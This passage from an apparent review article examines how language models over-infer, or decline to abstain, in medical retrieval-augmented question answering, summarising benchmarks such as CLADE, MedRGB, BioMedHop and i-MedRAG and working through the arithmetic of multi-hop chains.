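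Most of the extra answers in this experiment were right, with correct answers rising by 12.3 points and wrong ones by 5.1. The models may have known these facts better, because the facts came from pages that name the disease, and models answer such facts correctly more often closed-book. In some questions, the family name was also enough to rule out an unrelated disease among the options. A model can therefore sensibly use the family name to narrow the options, but it over-infers when it treats the narrower set as a settled answer.

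The effect also occurs outside medical text. When the researchers repeated the edit on questions about which species eat, infest or pollinate which others, abstention fell by 27.7 points if they kept the genus name.

### Why three simple fixes failed

Discarding low-confidence answers can help only if wrong answers have lower confidence than right ones. Rayeed and colleagues measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is equivalent to random guessing. AUROC was 0.73 to 0.87 on named pages and 0.59 to 0.72 on family-only pages. On family-only pages, Qwen2.5-14B's average confidence was 0.99 for wrong answers and 0.98 for right ones, so no confidence threshold could separate them well.

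Among Qwen2.5 models, precision on family-only pages rose from 38.1% at 0.5 billion parameters to 59.4% at 7 billion, but did not improve further at 14 billion.

The researchers also told the models to choose "Not enough information to tell" if the page named only a broad category. Abstention rose by 15.2 points on these family-only pages, but it also rose by 14.0 points on silent pages and by 9.1 on named pages, where correct answers fell by 6.3 points. The effect varied widely across the three models. OLMo 2's abstention on family-only pages rose from 18.1% to 56.3%, while Granite's hardly changed. The instruction made some models more reluctant to answer in general, without making them better at distinguishing a category from an answer.

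All five models date from 2024 and have 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, which is small compared with current frontier models. A frontier model might detect that "pneumonia" doesn't identify a particular pneumonia. But it would also have learned more about the drugs in training, and so might answer more often from memory. This experiment can't show which effect would be stronger.

### How far an ontology helps

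When a text names only the family a disease belongs to, an ontology can list the diseases in that family, which it can't do if the text names neither. Rayeed and colleagues tried to recover the exact disease this way for 410 facts whose text gave only the family. When they supplied the right family, the ontology's list had a median of 14 diseases and contained the answer 98.5% of the time.

Finding the right disease family was much harder. A typical drug article mentions five families, because it also covers side effects, warnings and other uses. A program that matched names in the text and pooled all the families it found produced a usable list containing the answer for only 19.8% of facts. Asking Qwen2.5-7B to pick the relevant family raised this to 30.0%. No method of picking could have exceeded 50.0%, because the candidates taken from the page did not include the right family for half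 of the facts.

The last step is to choose one disease from the list. Over all the steps, the name-matching version recovered a correct disease for 10.0% of facts, and the version in which the model picked the family did so for 26.8%.

These recovered answers may still be over-inferences. The most successful way of choosing from the list ignored the drug and picked the disease with the most PubMed abstracts. Given the right family, it was correct 46.8% of the time, against 35.9% for Qwen2.5-7B. A well-studied disease is a good guess, but the number of abstracts about it isn't evidence that this drug treats it. Together, the page and the ontology support only the claim that the answer is probably one of about fourteen diseases. Rayeed and colleagues recommend returning the list unless one candidate clearly leads.

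### The 2024 studies behind the question

Two studies from 2024 examined what models do when retrieved text is insufficient. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call text sufficient if it contains enough information to give a plausible answer to the question. This test doesn't require knowing the right answer, so a system can use it while answering. For multi-hop questions, the text must include the facts that connect each step to the next. For example, if the question is where Bob was born, a passage stating that his mother was born in New York is insufficient. It would be sufficient if it added that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York.

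The researchers used Gemini 1.5 Pro to label retrieved text as sufficient or insufficient, after its labels matched human labels on 93% of 115 hard examples. They then tested several models on three question sets, which were general-domain rather than medical. Two of the sets include multi-hop questions. The models received one fixed batch of text per question, so the study did not test repeated retrieval. On the multi-hop set Musique, the text was insufficient for 55.4% of the questions.

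Giving the models text lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate from 84.1% to 52% and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 18.6%, but barely changed GPT-4o's. Some of this drop is expected, since a model should answer more questions when it has the evidence. The wrong answers are more worrying. In a later summary, *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, Rashtchian and Juan (2025) report that Google's small model Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no text and 66.1% wrongly with insufficient text. The second figure covers only questions for which retrieval fell short, and those may be harder. *CLADE*'s page-effect formula corrects for this kind of difference.

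Models also correctly answered 35% to 62% of the questions for which the text was insufficient. Some of these answers were lucky guesses between two options. In other cases, the model supplied a missing link from memory. For example, one question asked which television role an actress in a certain film had played, and the text listed the film's actresses but not their other roles. An answer that relies on memory is an over-inference only if the system presents it as a finding from the text.

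A system that abstains whenever the text is insufficient loses many of these correct answers. Joren and colleagues instead combined the sufficiency label with the model's own confidence estimate, and had the system abstain when the combined score fell below a threshold. In the best case, this raised Gemma's accuracy on HotPotQA by more than 10 points for the same share of questions answered. On Musique, where Gemma got few questions right, the sufficiency label didn't help. Training models on examples with the answer "I don't know" was less successful, and the trained models still gave wrong answers more often than they abstained.

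*Comprehensive and Practical Evaluation of Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems for Medical Question Answering* (Ngo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduces the medical counterpart, MedRGB, which is built from four existing sets of medical questions. In its sufficiency test, a model receives some documents retrieved for the question and others taken from unrelated questions, and may reply "insufficient information". The researchers tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3-70b. The test involves no repeated searching, and its questions were not specifically selected to be multi-hop.

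When given five unrelated documents, GPT-4o-mini usually declined to answer the two sets of research questions, BioASQ and PubMedQA. It declined far less often when one of the five was replaced with a relevant document. The shares of wrong answers below are 100% minus the shares of correct answers and "insufficient information" replies.

| Question set | Relevant documents | "Insufficient information" | Correct | Wrong |
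|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioASQ | 0 of 5 | 90.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| BioASQ | 1 of 5 | 25.9% | 60.8% | 13.3% |
| PubMedQA | 0 of 5 | 97.2% | 0.8% | 2.0% |
| PubMedQA | 1 of 5 | 14.2% | 35.2% | 50.6% |
| MedQA | 0 of 5 | 31.7% | 54.6% | 13.7% |
| MedQA | 1 of 5 | 10.1% | 68.1% | 21.8% |
| MMLU (medical) | 0 of 5 | 52.4% | 43.5% | 4.1% |
| MMLU (medical) | 1 of 5 | 20.6% | 66.5% | 12.9% |

Most of the new answers were right on BioASQ but wrong on PubMedQA, where the answer to each question is yes, no or maybe. Adding one relevant document took the model from almost never being wrong on PubMedQA to being wrong half the time.

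Two features of the design weaken the comparison. A relevant document in MedRGB is one that the search returned for the question, and nobody established that it was enough to answer the question. Also, the condensed prompt that Ngo and colleagues print offers the reply "insufficient information" only when every document is irrelevant. A model that followed those instructions closely would have had little reason to give that reply when the set included one relevant document.

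Since 2024, researchers have paid more attention to the ways retrieved text can be inadequate. Besides their own result on broad categories, Rayeed and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Setiawan, *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, in which an instruction to abstain worked when passages were missing but failed when they were misleading. System builders have also begun using sufficiency to decide when to stop searching. In *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG*, Rashtchian and Juan (2026) describe a general-purpose system that keeps searching for sufficient context before it answers.

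### Committing without any documents

Retrieved text can't be the only cause, because models also commit to an answer too readily when they have no documents. The standard MedQA test, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, doesn't show whether a model would hold back when no option is right, because every question has a right answer among its options. Models have nearly saturated the test. The top score on Vals AI's *MedQA* leaderboard in April 2026 was 96.52%, and the firm no longer runs the test on new models.

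Handler and colleagues removed the right answer from half of a sample of 500 MedQA questions. They did the same with 490 questions from AfriMed-QA, a set from medical schools across Africa. They told the models they could abstain if no option was appropriate. On the altered MedQA questions, the five models still chose an option 55% to 81% of the time, and the AfriMed-QA results were almost the same.

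The researchers then added a safety instruction telling the models to abstain unless they were highly confident that an option was clearly correct. They also tested open-ended questions, using 861 HealthBench conversations and 191 adversarial queries that doctors had written to provoke unsafe answers. For these, the safety instruction told the models to express uncertainty when they lacked information and to recommend immediate care in possible emergencies. The table shows how often each model committed to an answer when it should not have, before and after the instruction.

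| Model | MedQA, right option removed | HealthBench | Adversarial queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 64% → 42% | 21% → 16% | 74% → 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81% → 65% | 25% → 19% | 59% → 51% |
| Grok 3 | 75% → 29% | 24% → 16% | 90% → 76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% → 48% | 34% → 28% | 77% → 62% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78% → 53% | 45% → 38% | 91% → 82% |

The instruction helped every model on every test. Grok 3 improved greatly but became less accurate on the intact multiple-choice questions, where the other four models lost only 1.0 point on average. This tradeoff was better than the one the small models in *CLADE* got from their instruction, but the tasks differ too much to attribute the difference to model size. Even with the instruction, the models still often committed to an answer when the evidence did not warrant one.

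In the HealthBench conversations, the models did worst when a patient left out important details and nothing sounded dangerous, answering without asking for more in 73% to 96% of these cases. When the missing details might have hidden an emergency, they gave advice without suitable urgency in 5% to 36% of cases. The two rates use different criteria, so they aren't directly comparable, but the difference fits Handler and colleagues' suggestion that models respond to signs of danger more readily than to gaps in the information.

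Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) found the same reluctance to abstain in *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty*. Their test, MedQAbstain, removes the right answer and adds the option "I abstain", with a warning about the clinical consequences. Leading models rarely chose it, even when the researchers hid the question and showed only the options. In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) found that models abstained more safely when the options included an explicit way to abstain, while larger models and more elaborate prompts brought little improvement.

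The wording of that option matters too. In *CLEAR*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on two exam sets and on difficult real cases published by *JAMA* and its sister journals. They replaced the right answer with one of three phrases: "None of the above", "I don't know" or "I need assistance". On the real cases, with the same three wrong options each time, GPT-5.2 chose "None of the above" about half the time, but "I don't know" in 25% of cases and "I need assistance" in 20%.

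When both "None of the above" and "I don't know" were available, the 17 models chose "I don't know" 5% to 9% of the time on average, depending on the question set, and a wrong answer 52% to 71% of the time. GPT-5.2 chose "I don't know" in fewer than 1% of cases. Adding the "I don't know" option increased the number of wrong answers for some models. GPT-5.2's wrong answers on the real cases rose by only 3 points, which could easily be noise in a sample of 400 questions.

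Guo and colleagues define a "humility deficit" as a model's accuracy when the right answer is present minus its abstention rate when the answer is absent. Within the Gemma 3 and Llama families, the deficit generally grew with model size. Larger models don't necessarily abstain less, because the deficit also grows when accuracy rises and abstention stays the same. On the real cases, GPT-4o abstained about 30% of the time, and the newer GPT-5.2 abstained more often.

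### Do multiple-choice tests exaggerate the problem?

Removing the correct option from a multiple-choice question tests whether a model notices that the answer is missing, not whether it over-infers. The patient description is still complete, so a good doctor could work out the answer and see that it isn't listed. In retrieval, the correct answer may be listed while the evidence for it is missing. A model could be good at noticing a missing option and still over-infer from a passage with too little evidence, or the reverse.

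Exam candidates also learn to pick the best available option, and the second-best treatment may be a reasonable one. The difference in GPT-5.2's behaviour between "None of the above" and "I don't know" is also partly reasonable, because "I don't know" would be untrue if the model had worked out the right answer but couldn't find it among the options.

It is unclear whether the exam format inflates the rate at which models wrongly commit to an answer. In Handler and colleagues' study, the five models did so on about 70% of the altered exam questions, compared with 30% of the open-ended HealthBench conversations and an average of 78% of the open-ended adversarial queries. A quarter to a third of the HealthBench conversations contained enough information to answer, so the models had fewer chances to fail there. Claude Opus 4.7 was the worst of the five on the altered exam questions but the best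 on the adversarial queries, so a multiple-choice score is weak evidence of which model will commit too readily in conversation.

For a more direct comparison, Rayeed and colleagues asked the three mid-sized models 120 of their questions without answer options. When the page didn't address the question, Qwen2.5-7B abstained 52.5% of the time, down from 83.8% in the multiple-choice test, and Granite abstained 45.0% of the time, down from 75.0%. OLMo 2 abstained slightly more often than before. These rates are imprecise because each type of page had only 40 questions, but they don't suggest that removing the options eliminates the tendency to answer anyway.

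The form of the answers did change. On family-only pages, no model named the exact disease in the key, and 17.5% to 45.0% of the answers gave the family itself. Rayeed and colleagues treat these family-level answers as another form of CLADE, because the question asked for a specific disease. But the page supports an answer of "hyperlipidemia", so that answer isn't an over-inference. The multiple-choice version didn't include the family as an option, so a model that would have given it had to name a specific disease or abstain. In this respect, the multiple-choice format does exaggerate the problem.

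Scoring also affects the result, because a test that counts only right answers rewards guessing. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes a radiology test that removes this incentive by giving full points for a confident right answer, deducting the same number for a confident wrong one, and giving 0 for "I don't know". If a model has a probability *p* of being right, a confident answer scores *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 of the full points on average, so guessing is better than "I don't know" only when *p* is above one half. Claude Fable 5 scored best under these rules, while Gemini 3 Pro had the highest plain accuracy. The models read images without retrieved documents, so the ranking reflects how well they judged their own readings and can't show which of them would go beyond a written source.

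## How joining separate facts produces unsupported conclusions

A model can over-infer even when every passage it retrieves is accurate, names the exact entity and fully supports its own link in the chain. In the Halden example, a model that concludes that calvoxamide treats the syndrome has read both passages correctly but added a premise found in neither, that the channel is overactive in these children and that blocking it would help them.

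### What two links leave open

Suppose the retrieved passages link a drug to the Halden channel and the channel to a syndrome. That is enough to say which drug acts on the channel, but not which drug treats the syndrome, because treatment is a direct relation between the drug and the syndrome.

Some relations still hold when separate facts are joined. The hippocampus is part of the temporal lobe and the temporal lobe is part of the brain, so the hippocampus is part of the brain. Most relations in medical research papers, such as "is associated with", "may cause" and "is used for", don't support this kind of inference.

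The facts being joined may describe different patients. Suppose a trial in adults shows that a drug lowers a certain protein, and a study of newborns shows that low levels of the protein protect the lungs. No group of patients appears in both studies, so together they don't show that the drug protects anyone's lungs. A checker that looks at each fact separately will miss this error because each fact is supported by its own study.

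### The arithmetic of a chain

Take a question with three hops, where the retrieved text supports each hop with probability 0.9. If the hops are independent, the probability that the text supports all three is:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729

More than a quarter of such answers would rest on at least one unsupported link.

Independence fails when the same problem affects several hops, for example when one unreliable article supplies two of the links. The general formula is:

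P(all three) = P(hop 1) × P(hop 2, given hop 1) × P(hop 3, given hops 1 and 2)

Suppose each of three hops is correct with probability 0.9. The probability that all three are correct is between 0.7 (1 − 3 × 0.1), if no two ever fail on the same question, and 0.9, if they always fail together. The estimate that assumes independence, 0.9³ ≈ 0.73, is therefore close to the worst case.

The 0.729 probability covers only the links. If the conclusion also needs a premise that joins them, and the text supplies that premise half the time, the probability that the text supports the conclusion falls to about 0.36.

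Correlations show how little two links can reveal about the relation between their endpoints. Suppose A and B correlate at 0.6, and so do B and C. It is tempting to conclude that A and C must rise and fall together. In fact, the correlation between A and C can take any value in this range:

*r*(AB) × *r*(BC) ± √[(1 − *r*(AB)²) × (1 − *r*(BC)²)] = 0.36 ± 0.64

So it can be anywhere from −0.28 to 1.

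The range is wide because A accounts for only 36% of the variation in B (0.6²), and C may follow the rest. To see how the correlation can be negative, let A and E be two uncorrelated quantities, each with variance 1, and set:

B = 0.6A + 0.8E
C = −0.28A + 0.96E

A and B can correlate at 0.6, and B and C at (0.6 × −0.28) + (0.8 × 0.96) = 0.6, even when A and C correlate at −0.28.

Multiplying the two correlations gives 0.36, but this is the correlation between A and C only if they have no remaining relation once B is held fixed, which can't be determined from the two correlations alone. Two equal correlations guarantee a positive correlation between A and C only when each is above about 0.71. If both are 0.3, the correlation between A and C could be anywhere from −0.82 to 1.

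### How medical chains go wrong

A model can mistake a shared gene or symptom for a treatment link. *Weaving Multi-Source Evidence for Biomedical Reasoning* (Tan, Liu et al., 2026) introduces BioMedHop, a test in which some questions name two diseases and ask which gene, symptom or body part they share. The shared item is the correct answer, but a model would over-infer if it went on to conclude that a drug for one disease treats the other. One disease can result from too much of a gene's activity and the other from too little, so a drug that helps in one could do harm in the other. A shared symptom is even weaker evidence. For example, aspirin lowers fever and malaria causes fever, but aspirin doesn't cure malaria.

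A model can also reverse a relation. Some BioMedHop questions follow a path from a body part to a gene, a disease, a compound and a mixture. The link between the disease and the compound is a contraindication, meaning doctors should avoid giving the compound to patients with that disease. A model that uses this link but ignores its label could recommend the compound as a treatment. Other paths include a protein whose level falls in a disease. A model might conclude from that link that the shortage causes the disease, when the disease may cause the shortage.

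A wrong bridge entity makes the later steps wrong too, yet each can look well supported because the next search may return excellent evidence about the wrong gene. Tan and colleagues' results suggest how a support check can miss this error. Their system, BioWeave, combines knowledge graphs with research abstracts and web pages, and includes a step that matches different names for the same entity. When they removed that step, accuracy on open-ended questions fell from 51.3% to 31.5%, but an LLM judge's score for evidence support fell only from 90.4% to 88.5%. Some of the lost answers were probably correct but used an unrecognised name, since the judge's score for correct answers fell less, from 69.8% to 58.2%.

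Generic terms cause a different problem because they create many connections in a knowledge graph, most of which mean very little. If "inflammation" has links to 1,000 diseases and drugs, it connects 499,500 pairs of them in two steps. Zi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Shattering the Shortcut*, call such terms hubs. In their example, a graph connects type 2 diabetes to fracture risk through "blood". A more informative path has four links: diabetes leads to a build-up of sugar-damaged proteins, the build-up suppresses bone-forming cells, this weakens bone, and weaker bone raises the risk of fracture.

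Zi and colleagues removed entities occurring more than 50 times in their source texts, along with a list of generic words such as "patient" and "treatment". This lengthened the average shortest path in their Chinese-language graph only slightly, from 3.549 links to 3.603. The longer paths aren't necessarily sound, and each extra link needs its own evidence.

### What the multi-hop tests score

Most multi-hop medical tests score only the final answer, so they can't detect over-inference.

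| Test | What the model receives | What the test scores | Can it detect over-inference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedHopQA | A question, plus whatever the team's system retrieves | The short answer | No |
| BioHopR | A question without documents | The answers, against a knowledge graph | No |
| ShatterMed-QA | A patient case with four options, and documents in one experiment | The chosen option | No, though the wrong choices give a hint about the reasoning |
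| BioMedHop | A question, plus evidence from a graph, documents, the web or a mixture | The answer, evidence support and completeness of reasoning | Partly |

Descriptions of MedHopQA differ on how many expert-curated questions it contains. The winning team's paper, *Ensemble multi-retrieval methodologies with reasoning model decision in multi-step biomedical QA*, reports 10,000, while the organisers' paper, *MedHopQA* (2026), reports 1,000. The organisers mixed those 1,000 into a public set of 10,000 and withheld the answers, which made it harder to tune a system to the scored questions. Taktashov and colleagues tested *MedHopper* on the 1,000.

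*Overview of the MedHopQA track at BioCreative IX* (2025) describes a competition in which 13 teams made 48 official submissions. Each scored question required facts from two linked Wikipedia articles. Teams had to give a short answer of up to three words and could add a longer one explaining the reasoning. The organisers scored the short answer by exact match and by a second measure that allowed different wording for the right concept. An unsupported claim in the longer answer did not lower a team's score.

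On MedHopQA, the best exact-match score was 87.30%, compared with 60.20% for a baseline model without a specialised system. When the winning team tested GPT-4o without documents on 45 practice questions, it scored a similar 0.60. A model can therefore answer many of these questions without joining any retrieved facts. The MedHopQA scores show that retrieval helps models reach the right answer, but not whether the retrieved text supports that answer.

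BioHopR takes its questions and answers from links in the knowledge graph PrimeKG. *Beyond Reachability* (2026), which tests whether a graph path carries the meaning a question requires, counts 7,633 two-hop questions among BioHopR's 10,127 questions. In the original BioHopR tests, o3-mini's precision was 37.93% on one-hop questions and 14.57% on two-hop questions. The second figure is close to the square of the first (14.4%), as one would expect if a two-hop question required two independent one-hop steps. The match may be a coincidence, because the one-hop questions are not the individual steps of the two-hop ones and many questions have several right answers. The models answered without documents, so the scores can't show whether a model's conclusions go beyond retrieved evidence.

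### A trap that few models fell into

Zi and colleagues used their pruned graph to build ShatterMed-QA, a test of 10,558 multiple-choice questions in English and Chinese. A language model wrote each patient case from a two-hop chain and left out the name of the bridge entity. One wrong option is a trap that follows from a closely related mechanism. In the diabetes example, the right answer concerns bone-forming cells, while the trap concerns nerve-supporting cells, which are damaged by a different chemical build-up. Both options describe real complications of diabetes, so the solver has to work out which mechanism fits the patient.

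Zi and colleagues tested 21 models without documents and calculated the share of each model's errors in which it chose the trap answer. For GPT-5-mini the share was 53.03%, compared with the 33.3% expected from choosing randomly among the three wrong options. They conclude that leading models rely on shortcuts. But GPT-5-mini made only 66 errors on 2,019 hard questions, so it chose the trap about 35 times (1.7% of the questions). For the other seven commercial models, the trap accounted for 31.8% to 43.5% of errors.

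The 33.3% baseline also assumes that a model that errs is equally likely to choose any of the three wrong options. The researchers designed the trap to be plausible, so even a model that reasoned through the bridge and made a mistake would probably choose it more often than the other two. A high share of trap errors is therefore weak evidence of a shortcut.

In another experiment, the researchers retested each model on the questions it had missed, placing the paragraph that named the bridge among other retrieved documents. GPT-5-mini corrected 44 of its 66 errors, so it could evidently use the missing fact in most cases. The older medical model Meditron-7B corrected 50 of 685. The experiment tests multi-hop medical reasoning over retrieved text, but not repeated retrieval. It scores only the chosen option, and because it retests only missed questions, it doesn't count right answers that the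 added documents might have turned wrong.

Three physicians reviewed a sample of the questions, including all 327 hard ones in Chinese. Of those 327, they judged 21 incorrect and 33 ambiguous, and found that 9 conflicted with updated guidelines. GPT-5-mini disagreed with the answer key on only 12 of the 327, so it must have agreed with the key on at least 9 of the 21 that the physicians judged incorrect. Matching the key is therefore poor evidence that a model reasoned soundly.

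### BioMedHop scores the path as well as the answer

BioMedHop comes closest to testing for over-inference. Each of its 10,045 questions has a reference path, the set of entities and links that determines the answer. Some questions ask for an item that two entities share, and others ask for the disease that fits three clues. Chains of four links are used in 42.0% of the questions. Tan and colleagues checked answers automatically and also used an LLM to score whether the evidence supported each answer and whether the reasoning covered the necessary steps.

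BioWeave searches again when it detects a missing hop, so its results cover multi-hop medical reasoning with repeated retrieval. The main tests used GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023.

| Question type | Correct answer | Evidence support | Complete reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item shared by two entities | 65.5% | 91.0% | 80.0% |
| Disease that fits three clues | 57.4% | 86.0% | 76.0% |
| Disease in a four-link chain | 70.9% | 92.0% | 86.0% |
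| Number of diseases that fit a chain | 45.4% | 85.0% | 78.0% |

The support score was well above the rate of correct answers for every type of question, so many of the supported answers must have been wrong. This suggests that the judge accepted relevant evidence as support even when it didn't establish the answer. In the counting questions, for example, a system can find good evidence for several diseases and still miss one or count the same disease twice.

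The judge's scores for models without retrieval are a bigger reason to doubt the evidence-support measure. On the shared-item questions, the judge marked 13.3% of GPT-4 Turbo's answers correct but gave it 58.0% for evidence support, even though the model had only a plain prompt and no retrieved documents. The judge may have credited facts that the model recited from memory. If so, the score doesn't measure whether retrieved text supports the model's claims, which is what matters for over-inference.

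Tan and colleagues compared the judge with two other models on 500 answers. The judge agreed with them on evidence support 74.2% and 78.6% of the time. Agreement on the type of error was lower, at 58.6% and 63.5%. These comparisons measure how consistent the models are with one another, and all three could be lenient in the same way.

The researchers also checked, without relying on the judge's assessment of support, how many links of the reference path BioWeave's graph search had retrieved for the questions it answered correctly. The search had found the complete path for 65% of correct answers to shared-item questions, 42% for four-link chains and 18% for three-clue questions. For about 23% of the correct chain answers, it had found none of the links.

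Not all of these correct answers are over-inferences. Research abstracts or web pages may have supplied the missing links, and a different path can sometimes establish the same answer. But the figures show which answers are worth checking against everything the system retrieved.

BioMedHop's separate averages for accuracy and support don't show how many answers are correct but unsupported. If 70% of a system's answers are correct and 90% are supported, anywhere from 0% to 10% could be correct but unsupported.

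### A winning system that always answers

The system that won the MedHopQA track never abstains. It produces three candidate answers to each question. For the first, a model writes a passage that might answer the question, and the system searches Wikipedia with that passage. For the second, a model writes a reasoned answer, and the system searches with that instead. The third comes from a model with web search. A final model then compares the candidates and picks the one it rates most accurate, or answers the question itself if it finds none of them suitable.

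The system used GPT-4o, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in the competition, and the team reports an official exact-match score of 0.84. The organisers report a higher score, 87.30%, for the best submission, and neither paper explains the difference. In 2026 the team replaced these models with Gemini 3 Pro for the candidates and GPT-5.2 for the final choice, and the score rose to 0.87.

With the newer models, GPT-5.2 rejected all three candidates and answered from parametric knowledge in 2.7% of cases. Abstaining made most sense in these cases, because GPT-5.2 had just rejected the retrieved answers. The team describes this fallback as a safety net, and it was a sensible choice for the competition because exact-match scoring rewards guessing. In a clinic, a doctor would need to know that the answer did not come from the retrieved text.

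The 2.7% probably underestimates how often the system relied on memory. A candidate can also contain facts from the memory of the model that wrote it, and two of the three searches begin with text that a model writes before reading anything. If that text names the wrong bridge entity, the search will tend to return passages about that entity.

The final model's choice was also biased in some versions of the system. The system scored 0.84 when Gemini 3 Pro wrote all three candidates and chose among them, compared with 0.87 when GPT-5.2 made the choice instead. The team found that Gemini 3 Pro strongly favoured the web-search candidate and attributed this to self-preference, the known tendency of LLM judges to favour their own text.

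Self-preference can't fully explain why Gemini 3 Pro favoured the web-search candidate. In that version it had also written the other two candidates, and the other final models favoured the web-search candidate too. Whatever the cause, a model that has already joined facts without support is a poor choice to check the resulting conclusion.

Comparing candidates also didn't improve the best score. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.87 with the first search method alone, the same as with the full system. The team argues, using case studies, that the full system gives better explanations. That may be true, but MedHopQA doesn't score explanations.

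### Accepting false causal links

A chain can also fail when the model accepts a causal claim it should have rejected as one of the links. *Medical Causal Hypothesis Verification with Large Language Models* (Ahmed, Islam and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini Pro, on 17 hypotheses, such as whether poor circulation in the leg veins causes chronic foot ulcers. The hypotheses came from diagnosis codes for diabetic patients who repeatedly visited emergency rooms, and four clinicians had judged 11 of them true and 6 false. The models had to say whether scientific evidence supported each hypothesis and cite three papers if it did. Each hypothesis concerned a single causal link rather than a chain.

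Precision, the share of accepted hypotheses that were true, ranged from 0.69 to 0.79. A model that accepted every hypothesis would have scored 0.65, because 11 of the 17 were true. The models' tendency to accept hypotheses is clearer from specificity, the share of false hypotheses that they rejected, which ranged from 0.17 to 0.50. Five of the eight models accepted all 11 true hypotheses and 5 of the 6 false ones. Llama 4 Maverick had the highest specificity, rejecting 3 of the 6 false hypotheses. GPT-4o was the exception to the general tendency, because it also missed many of the true hypotheses.

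The prompt's instruction to imagine being a researcher who is "trying to provide evidence for the hypothesis" may account for part of this, because it encourages the model to answer yes. There were also only six false hypotheses, so one answer changes a model's specificity by about 17 percentage points.

The models' citations were much worse than their verdicts. Of the 369 papers the eight models cited, 103 existed. Of those, 67 supported the hypothesis and 7 reported only an association. Fabrication was therefore much more common here than treating a real association as a cause. These results can't show how often models over-infer from retrieved text, because Ahmed and colleagues established which models had searched for documents by asking the models, and a model's account of its own searching is unreliable.

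Some of the models reasoned well when they rejected a claim. Gemini Pro, for example, rejected a false hypothesis connecting high blood fats with vaccination, explaining that age, other illnesses and how often people see a doctor could produce an association between the two. A model joining facts from separate passages would need to check for such alternative explanations at every causal link. If it accepted false links as often as most of these models did, it would miss a single false link in a chain about five times in six.

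## What repeated retrieval adds

Repeated retrieval may lead a model to drop a false link it has accepted if a later search turns up contrary evidence, but it can also reinforce the link. The model puts a tentative conclusion into its next query, and the search engine returns text that fits the conclusion because it ranks passages by how well they match the query. The model then treats that text as confirmation, even though the same query would have returned similar text if the conclusion were false.

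### The loop in four searches

Suppose a user asks what treats Halden syndrome, and the system searches four times.

| Search | Query | Passage returned | Model's note |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Halden syndrome treatment | Children with the syndrome carry KVX3 variants more often than healthy children do. | KVX3 may be the cause. |
| 2 | drugs acting on KVX3 | Calvoxamide blocks the KVX3 channel and may reduce seizures in adults with focal epilepsy. | Calvoxamide may treat the syndrome. |
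| 3 | calvoxamide seizures children | In a small trial, calvoxamide reduced seizures in children with focal epilepsy. | It works in children, so it probably treats the syndrome. |
| 4 | calvoxamide dose children | Children with focal epilepsy start on 2 mg/kg a day. | Calvoxamide treats the syndrome. Start at 2 mg/kg a day. |

Every passage is accurate, but none mentions both the drug and the syndrome. The third passage adds evidence that calvoxamide works in children with focal epilepsy, but that trial would have had the same result whether or not the drug helps in Halden syndrome. By the fourth query, the model is looking up a dose for a treatment it has not shown to work for the syndrome. The third query would have been more useful if the model had searched for whether the variants make the channel more or less active.

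Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a passage should change the model's confidence:

odds after reading = odds before × (chance of finding the passage if the conclusion is true ÷ chance of finding it if the conclusion is false)

Suppose the model starts by giving its conclusion a 20% chance of being true. Its query names the drug, so the search is 90% likely to return an encouraging passage if the conclusion is true and 80% likely if it is false. Three such passages should raise the probability only to about 26%. If the model behaves as though a false conclusion would produce an encouraging passage just 30% of the time, the same three passages raise it to 87%. Both results assume that the passages are independent. A passage that repeats a trial already described in another should add nothing.

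### What the model carries forward

The table has a column for notes because many systems pass the model's notes, instead of the full passages, from one search to the next. Xiong and colleagues took this approach in *i-MedRAG*, which they describe as the first medical system to use follow-up queries. They introduced it in *Improving Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Medicine with Iterative Follow-up Questions* (Xiong, Jin and colleagues, 2024). It works as follows:

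1. The model reads the question and writes one or more search queries.
2. For each query, the system retrieves documents and the model writes an answer from them.
3. The system adds the query and the answer to a history, leaving out the documents.
4. The model reads the question and the history, then writes new queries.
5. After a set number of rounds, the model answers the original question from the history.

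If the model over-infers in step 2, it has no source text in later rounds to check the note against. In the guideline test by Zhang and colleagues, 6.0% of quoted claims overstated their quotation. If each note independently had a 6% chance of overstating its source, a history of eight notes would contain at least one overstatement about 39% of the time (1 − 0.94⁸). Many of these overstatements would not affect the final answer, but the model could not identify the ones that did.

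The main worked example for *i-MedRAG* shows why follow-up queries are still necessary. In the question, a man with bladder cancer loses some hearing after chemotherapy, and the model must say how the drug responsible works against cancer. With a single search, GPT-3.5 replied that it could not determine the answer, because neither the question nor the documents named the drug. The first two rounds of *i-MedRAG* also failed to identify it. In the third round, the model asked which chemotherapy drug for this cancer can cause hearing loss, and the answer was cisplatin. It then used its fourth query to ask how cisplatin works, which led to the right option, cross-linking of DNA.

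If the model had named the wrong drug in the third round, the fourth search would have found an equally clear description of how that drug works.

Xiong and colleagues tested two models on medical questions that often need several steps of reasoning, but they scored only the chosen option. Replacing a single search with *i-MedRAG*'s repeated searches raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on MedQA from 66.61% to 69.68%. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 66.54% to either 73.61% or 75.02%, as the paper reports both figures. On the medical part of MMLU, where the questions are simpler, both models gained less than half a percentage point, and accuracy levelled off or began to fall after one or two rounds.

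Later medical systems also rely on notes. *Hybrid-IR* (2026) keeps the sub-questions and answers from earlier rounds and uses them to guide the next search. The system in *Iterative Multimodal Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Question Answering* (2026) labels each finding with the round that produced it, so that someone can check where a claim came from. This system allows three rounds, and its prompt requires an answer in the third. A model that still lacks the evidence by then must over-infer, answer from memory or go against the prompt.

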